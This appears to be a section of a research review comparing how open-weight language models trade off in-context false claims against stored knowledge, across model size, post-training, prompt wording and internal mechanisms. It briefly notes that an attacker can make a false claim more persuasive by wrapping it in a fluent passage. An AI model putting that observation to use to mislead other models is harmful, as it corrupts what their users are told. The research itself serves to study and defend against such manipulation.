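Fouilhé and colleagues compared the behaviour of 31 open-weight models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, with between 124 million and 32 billion parameters. They gave the models false statements about capitals, official languages, athletes' sports, book authors, company headquarters and company founders.

Larger models generally answered from memory more often. The Spearman correlation between model size and the rate of memory answers was 0.53 over all models and relations together. This measure compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. For single relations, the correlation ranged from 0.43 for official languages to 0.81 for book authors and company founders.

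The trend was less consistent within families. Larger Pythia models tended to give fewer memory answers about company headquarters, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and memory answers. The GPT-2 models never gave the memory answer for three of the six relations. Among the Qwen3 base models, the correlation averaged 0.85 across relations, but among the post-trained Qwen3 models it was only 0.14 for capitals. Each version of Ministral-3 comes in three sizes, so even a correlation of 1 would occur by chance one time in six.

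The models behaved much more alike when a fluent passage supported the false claim. With a bare false sentence (a substitution conflict), the share of answers that followed the context ranged from 39% to 94%. With a fluent passage (a coherent conflict), the share rose in every model, reaching 82% to 97% in 28 of them. Only the three Ministral-3 Instruct models were lower, at 71% to 76%. Much of the difference between families therefore applies to bare false sentences, and an attacker can easily write a fluent passage instead.

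### Taking stored knowledge out first

Some models give few memory answers because they know few of the facts. Suppose one model knows 50% of the facts in a test and gives the memory answer to 20% of all the questions, while another knows 90% and gives it to 36%. The second seems more resistant, but

share of known facts kept = share of memory answers / share of facts known

This is 40% for both models (20/50 for the first and 36/90 for the second). The calculation assumes that memory answers come only from facts the model knows. A lucky guess on an unknown fact would make the model look more resistant than it is.

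Fouilhé and colleagues found that recall with no false sentence in the context rose from 13% in the smallest Pythia model to 53% in the largest, and from 28% to 64% in the Qwen3 base models. The correlation between model size and answering from memory was weakest for capitals and official languages, the two relations that even fairly small models recall well. It was 0.77 or higher for the other relations, but much of that may reflect facts that small models never learned.

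Stored knowledge doesn't explain every difference. Qwen3 and Ministral-3, two base models with 14 billion parameters, can both recall most capitals. Ministral kept the memory answer in about 67% of the prompts about capitals, and Qwen in about 28%. But over all six relations, Ministral gave more context answers than Qwen (73% against 40%), so which model looks more susceptible to context depends on the kind of fact.

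Checking each fact separately is better than dividing two averages. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026) did this for 16 models from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3 families in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*. For each fact, they asked the model two yes-or-no questions, such as whether Paris is the capital of France and whether London is. They kept the fact only if the model answered both correctly, then asked both again after a false claim. Larger Llama 3 and Gemma 3 models gave context answers less often than smaller ones, but Qwen3 instruct models gave them often at every size. Llama 3 models gave fewer context answers than models of similar size in the other families.

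The size trend therefore doesn't come only from facts that small models fail to recall, but the filter is imperfect. A model guessing at random would answer both questions correctly a quarter of the time, and these lucky guesses would count as known facts. If small models guess more, some of their extra context answers may concern facts they never knew.

In this test, a model accepts the false claim by answering "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. It can't produce those answers directly by copying "London" or another token from the passage, so some of the differences between families must involve how models use a claim, as well as how strongly they copy its words.

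### The same model with different wording

Rewording a prompt can change a model's answers as much as switching to another model family. When Fouilhé and colleagues gave Qwen3-14B a false sentence followed by a question such as "What is the capital of Poland?", it favoured the answer from memory in 0% of cases. That rose to 71% when the prompt ended with "The capital of Poland is" and to 95% with "Of course, the capital of Poland is". The paper's abstract gives the largest effect of wording as 80 points, but the full results reach 95. Wording shifted the rate by up to 90 points in Pythia-12B and 82 in a Ministral-3 model, but by no more than 16 in GPT-2.

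Unrelated text also affected model families differently. Adding about 128 tokens on plant-cell biology between the false sentence and the question raised context answers from 29% to 93% in Pythia-2.8B but lowered them by 39 points in the smallest Ministral-3 base model. A mechanism measured with only one prompt could therefore seem to explain a difference between these models that reverses when the prompt gets longer.

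The models were more alike in the depth at which the two answers separate. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the logit lens to 500 prompts about capitals for each combination of wording and filler. In every family, the scores of the two answers separated clearly only in the second half of the network. The rough location of the competition therefore can't explain why Qwen and Ministral answer differently. The models may still differ in earlier steps that the lens doesn't detect, or in which late components separate the answers.

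### False rules instead of false facts

In *When Context Misleads*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that larger models are slightly less resistant to false information. Their test, FakeContext-Bench, contains 3,500 questions based on 700 false rules in seven subjects, including physics, history and statistics. In one example, a user claims that force equals mass times *final* velocity divided by time, and gives three worked answers based on it. The model must then find the actual net force on a 4 kg object that speeds up from 12 to 18 metres per second in 3 seconds. The false rule gives 24 newtons, but the correct answer, calculated from the change in velocity, is 8 newtons.

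The main score, the Reality Rate, is the share of correct answers among all answers that are either correct or follow the false rule. In Qwen3 base models, it fell from 27.6% at 0.6 billion parameters to 24.1% at 14 billion, while accuracy on an ordinary test of learning from examples rose from 45% to 72%. The decline is small, and most of it occurred between 8 and 14 billion parameters, since the models with 4 and 8 billion scored 27.7% and 27.5%, almost the same as the smallest.

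Recent large models varied much more:

| Model | Correct answer | Answer from the false rule | Neither | Reality Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.6% | 40.4% | 10.0% | 55.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 40.3% | 49.7% | 10.0% | 44.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.2% | 53.2% | 7.6% | 42.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.4% | 54.5% | 8.1% | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.4% | 56.5% | 10.1% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.9% | 81.9% | 5.2% | 13.6% |

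These results aren't directly comparable with those for capitals. The prompt doesn't give 24 as the answer, so the model has to apply the false rule instead of copying an answer. It may also treat the worked examples as a pattern to continue, even though the question is about the actual force.

The score also counts questions that a model might get wrong anyway. With both the false rule and the examples removed, the Reality Rate of the Qwen3 base models rose by 44 points on average, to roughly 70%. Almost a third of the counted answers therefore matched the false rule even though the models had not been shown it, perhaps because many of the rules imitate common mistakes. A fair comparison would first remove those questions for each model.

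Li and colleagues looked for an internal cause by searching the last 12 of the 36 layers in Qwen3-4B Base for feed-forward neurons that became more active when the prompt included examples and whose output favoured the false rule's answer. They found candidates mostly in the last three layers. They then tested these neurons on 209 rules they hadn't used in the search, by replacing each neuron's activation with its value from the same prompt without examples.

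Replacing 50 neurons moved the logit gap by only 0.07 towards the correct answer. If the false answer led by 1.5, that would lower its share of the two answers' combined probability from 82% to 81%. Replacing random sets of similar neurons had almost no effect, which suggests that these 50 contribute something. But replacing 20 neurons moved the gap by 0.047, only about 1.3 times the standard error. The search covered only late layers, so it can't show that the main cause lies there. It also covered only one model, so it can't explain why Gemini follows false rules more often than GPT.

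### Why post-training results disagree

Researchers have reported that post-training makes models both more and less likely to follow a false passage:

| Study | Models | Test | Change after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Pythia-6.9B, OLMo-7B | Questions about capitals | More context answers |
| Pandere and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B, Gemma-3-4B | Bare sentences, partly repeated | Fewer context answers |
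| Fouilhé and colleagues | Qwen3, 0.6 to 14 billion parameters | Six relations | Memory answers down 12.7 points |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Ministral-3 Instruct | Six relations | Memory answers up 20.9 points |
| Fouilhé and colleagues | Ministral-3 Reasoning | Six relations | Memory answers down 5.0 points |
| Du and colleagues | Llama 3, Gemma 3, Qwen3 | Yes-or-no questions about known facts | Fewer context answers in most pairs, more in Qwen3-8B |

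Post-training had opposite effects in Qwen3 and Ministral-3 Instruct on the same prompts, so differences between prompts can't fully explain the variation across models. Missing knowledge can't fully explain it either, because Qwen3-8B remained an exception when Du and colleagues tested only facts that each model knew.

The tuning data may also matter, as it did in Kim and colleagues' small models. Li and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.1-8B in different ways and tested them with false rules. The base model's Reality Rate was 20.5%. The rate was 4.3% for a copy trained to follow examples across many tasks, and 43.3% for a copy whose training also included examples of rules that don't apply to the question.

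Prompt wording could still account for some of the disagreement. Fouilhé and colleagues measured the effect of post-training with direct questions, whereas Pandere and colleagues asked models to complete a sentence. Switching between these formats changed Qwen3-14B's answers substantially, so post-training may have made Qwen3 more likely to follow the passage when it answers a question, but not when it completes a sentence.

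Averages also hide large differences within a family. After post-training, Qwen3-8B answered from memory 60 points less often for book authors but 5 points more often for capitals. As in the tests by Pandere and colleagues, the prompts had no chat formatting, and the reasoning models had only ten tokens in which to answer. Testing each pair of models on the same known facts, using several wordings, with and without chat formatting, could separate these explanations.

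### Stronger recall or stronger copying

Within a single model, firmly stored facts are often harder to override. In the two-turn test by Jeripity Venkata, each one-unit rise in the logarithm of a subject's page views cut the odds that the model answered from context by 31% to 40%, depending on the model. Fouilhé and colleagues instead used how often a country's name appears in text, and found a clear effect of this kind in 17 of their 31 models.

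Qwen3-14B showed no such effect, but it gave so few memory answers that one could hardly have appeared. Qwen3-Base-14B is a better exception, because its rate of memory answers stayed between 21% and 32% for both rare and common countries. Fouilhé and colleagues suggest that a model trained on 36 trillion tokens may store even rare countries firmly. If so, this model gave the context answer in most prompts even though it stored the facts firmly. The small model that Kim and colleagues trained on consistent documents also followed false passages about facts it recalled almost perfectly. Strength of recall may therefore be more useful for predicting which facts a given model will drop in favor of the context than for predicting which models will do so.

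Strength of copying can even predict the wrong direction. Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *Better and Worse with Scale*, measured how contextual entrainment, the boost that a word's logit gets from appearing in the prompt, changes with model size. They tested Cerebras-GPT models with 111 million to 13 billion parameters. A false claim such as "The capital of Germany is Munich" raised the logit of the false answer by 9.69 in the smallest model and 2.30 in the largest. An unrelated word, such as "Calculator", rose by 0.82 in the smallest and 1.97 in the largest. The results followed a power law:

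rise in logit = *a* × *N*^*b*

The effects of false claims and random words scaled as *N*^*b*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *b* was −0.33 for false claims and +0.22 for random words. Doubling the model's size therefore cut the effect of a false claim by about 20% and raised the effect of a random word by about 16%. In Pythia, too, the effect of false claims fell with size and the effect of random words rose. A researcher who measured copying only with random words would wrongly expect larger models to be more susceptible to false claims.

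Using the rise after a false claim instead would fix the direction, but that measure is so close to susceptibility that it would mostly restate the difference. Logits may also differ in scale between models. The study measured only outputs, so it doesn't show which components weaken the effect of false claims in larger models.

Larger models may respond more to what a sentence claims and less to the words it contains. Fouilhé and colleagues tested this by changing the false sentence to say that the named city is *not* the capital. Pythia-160M preferred that city in 96% of prompts with the original sentence and 97% with the negated one. For Pythia-12B, the rate fell from 51% to 9%. The smallest model apparently copied the city whether the sentence asserted or denied that it was the capital.

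### The balance between heads

A susceptible model might have stronger context heads, weaker memory heads, or both. Researchers can't compare this balance head by head across model families. In *The Truth Stays in the Family*, Choi, Choi and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on each attention head to separate truthful answers from answers that contradict the provided text or image, and scored each head by its probe's accuracy.

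Vicuna-7B and two models built from it had similar scores at the same head positions, with correlations of 0.51 to 0.64 even when the researchers used different data for each model. The correlation between Vicuna-7B and the unrelated Mistral-7B was only 0.04 to 0.08. Head 6 in layer 9 of one family therefore has no particular relation to head 6 in layer 9 of another. This isn't surprising, because nothing makes separate training runs give the same role to heads in the same position.

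Researchers could more easily compare the total contribution of all context heads across models, if they adjusted for differences in logit scale. The superposition index that Pandere and colleagues used wouldn't be enough, because it doesn't measure how strong the heads are. The probe scores from Choi and colleagues wouldn't be enough either, because they don't measure how much a head raises the logit of the copied or recalled answer.

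### How a model reads a claim's authority

Two models might copy and recall equally well but respond differently to signs that a claim is reliable. *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) compares sentences such as "The grass is definitely purple" with "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". Qwen2.5-7B gave the answer from the context about 90% of the time when the claim was stated confidently and 14% of the time when it was presented as a rumour.

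They first looked for an internal direction that represents authority, using prompts that made true claims. At each layer, they averaged the residual stream over confident prompts and over doubtful ones, and subtracted one average from the other. The context in these prompts didn't conflict with the model's stored knowledge, so the direction couldn't simply represent which of the two the model follows when they conflict.

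They then took matched pairs of false prompts and, within each pair, swapped the stream's value along this direction at eight layers. To calculate gap closure, they added the rise in context answers for rumours to the fall in context answers for confident claims, then divided the sum by the original difference between the two. Gap closure was 68% in Qwen2.5-7B, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B.

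These figures make the effect sound larger than it is, because gap closure counts the changes in both rates. An exchange that completely swapped the two rates would give 200%. For example, suppose an exchange raises context answers from 14% to 40% for rumours and lowers them from 90% to 64% for confident claims. The difference shrinks from 76 points to 24, so gap closure is 68%, but each rate has moved only about a third of the way to the other's original value.

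In Qwen, the effect was 18 times that of the strongest direction in one set of controls. In Llama and OLMo, it was two to three times that of the strongest control direction, and it barely exceeded the effect of a second type of control. The evidence for a specific authority signal is therefore much stronger in Qwen.

The direction also transferred poorly between tasks. On questions about what objects are made of, a direction learned from colours closed 9% of the gap, while one learned from materials closed 57%. In a test on US states and countries, authority could be read almost perfectly from the model's activity, but swapping its value in a single layer changed the rate of context answers by less than 4 points.

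Du and colleagues found behavioural evidence that models differ in how they respond to such signals. Across their models, appeals to authority were more persuasive than average and uncertain claims were less so. In Gemma 3 and the Qwen3 instruct models, the larger models' responses also varied more with how a false claim was expressed. Sensitivity to authority could plausibly explain some differences between models, but no one has yet shown that the internal signal is stronger in the models that accept more falsehoods.

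### No study found that meets all four conditions

A limited search of recent papers found no study that meets all four conditions, though one may exist. Shih and colleagues come closest to the third, since they exchanged naturally occurring values between prompts in the same model and measured the effect on answers. But they didn't test whether equalising the signal makes two models more alike. Minder and colleagues came closer to the second when they found that a steering direction's values correlated with performance across versions of Llama. However, they measured how well the models followed instructions about which source to use, not susceptibility. Other proposed signals, such as the attention patterns behind D-SCAN, come from detailed analysis of a single model.

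The base and instruct versions of Ministral-3 8B would be a good pair for a full test. When asked the same direct questions about capitals, the base model gave about 43% memory answers and the instruct model 88%. Their heads are likely to correspond because the models belong to the same family. Researchers could keep only the capitals that both models know, measure how much the memory heads contribute in each, and strengthen those heads in the base model to match the instruct model. If this removed most of the 45-point difference, and did so again with other wordings and with questions about book authors, it would explain the difference for this pair. Researchers could then test whether the same measure, summed over heads, also accounts for the difference between Ministral and Qwen.
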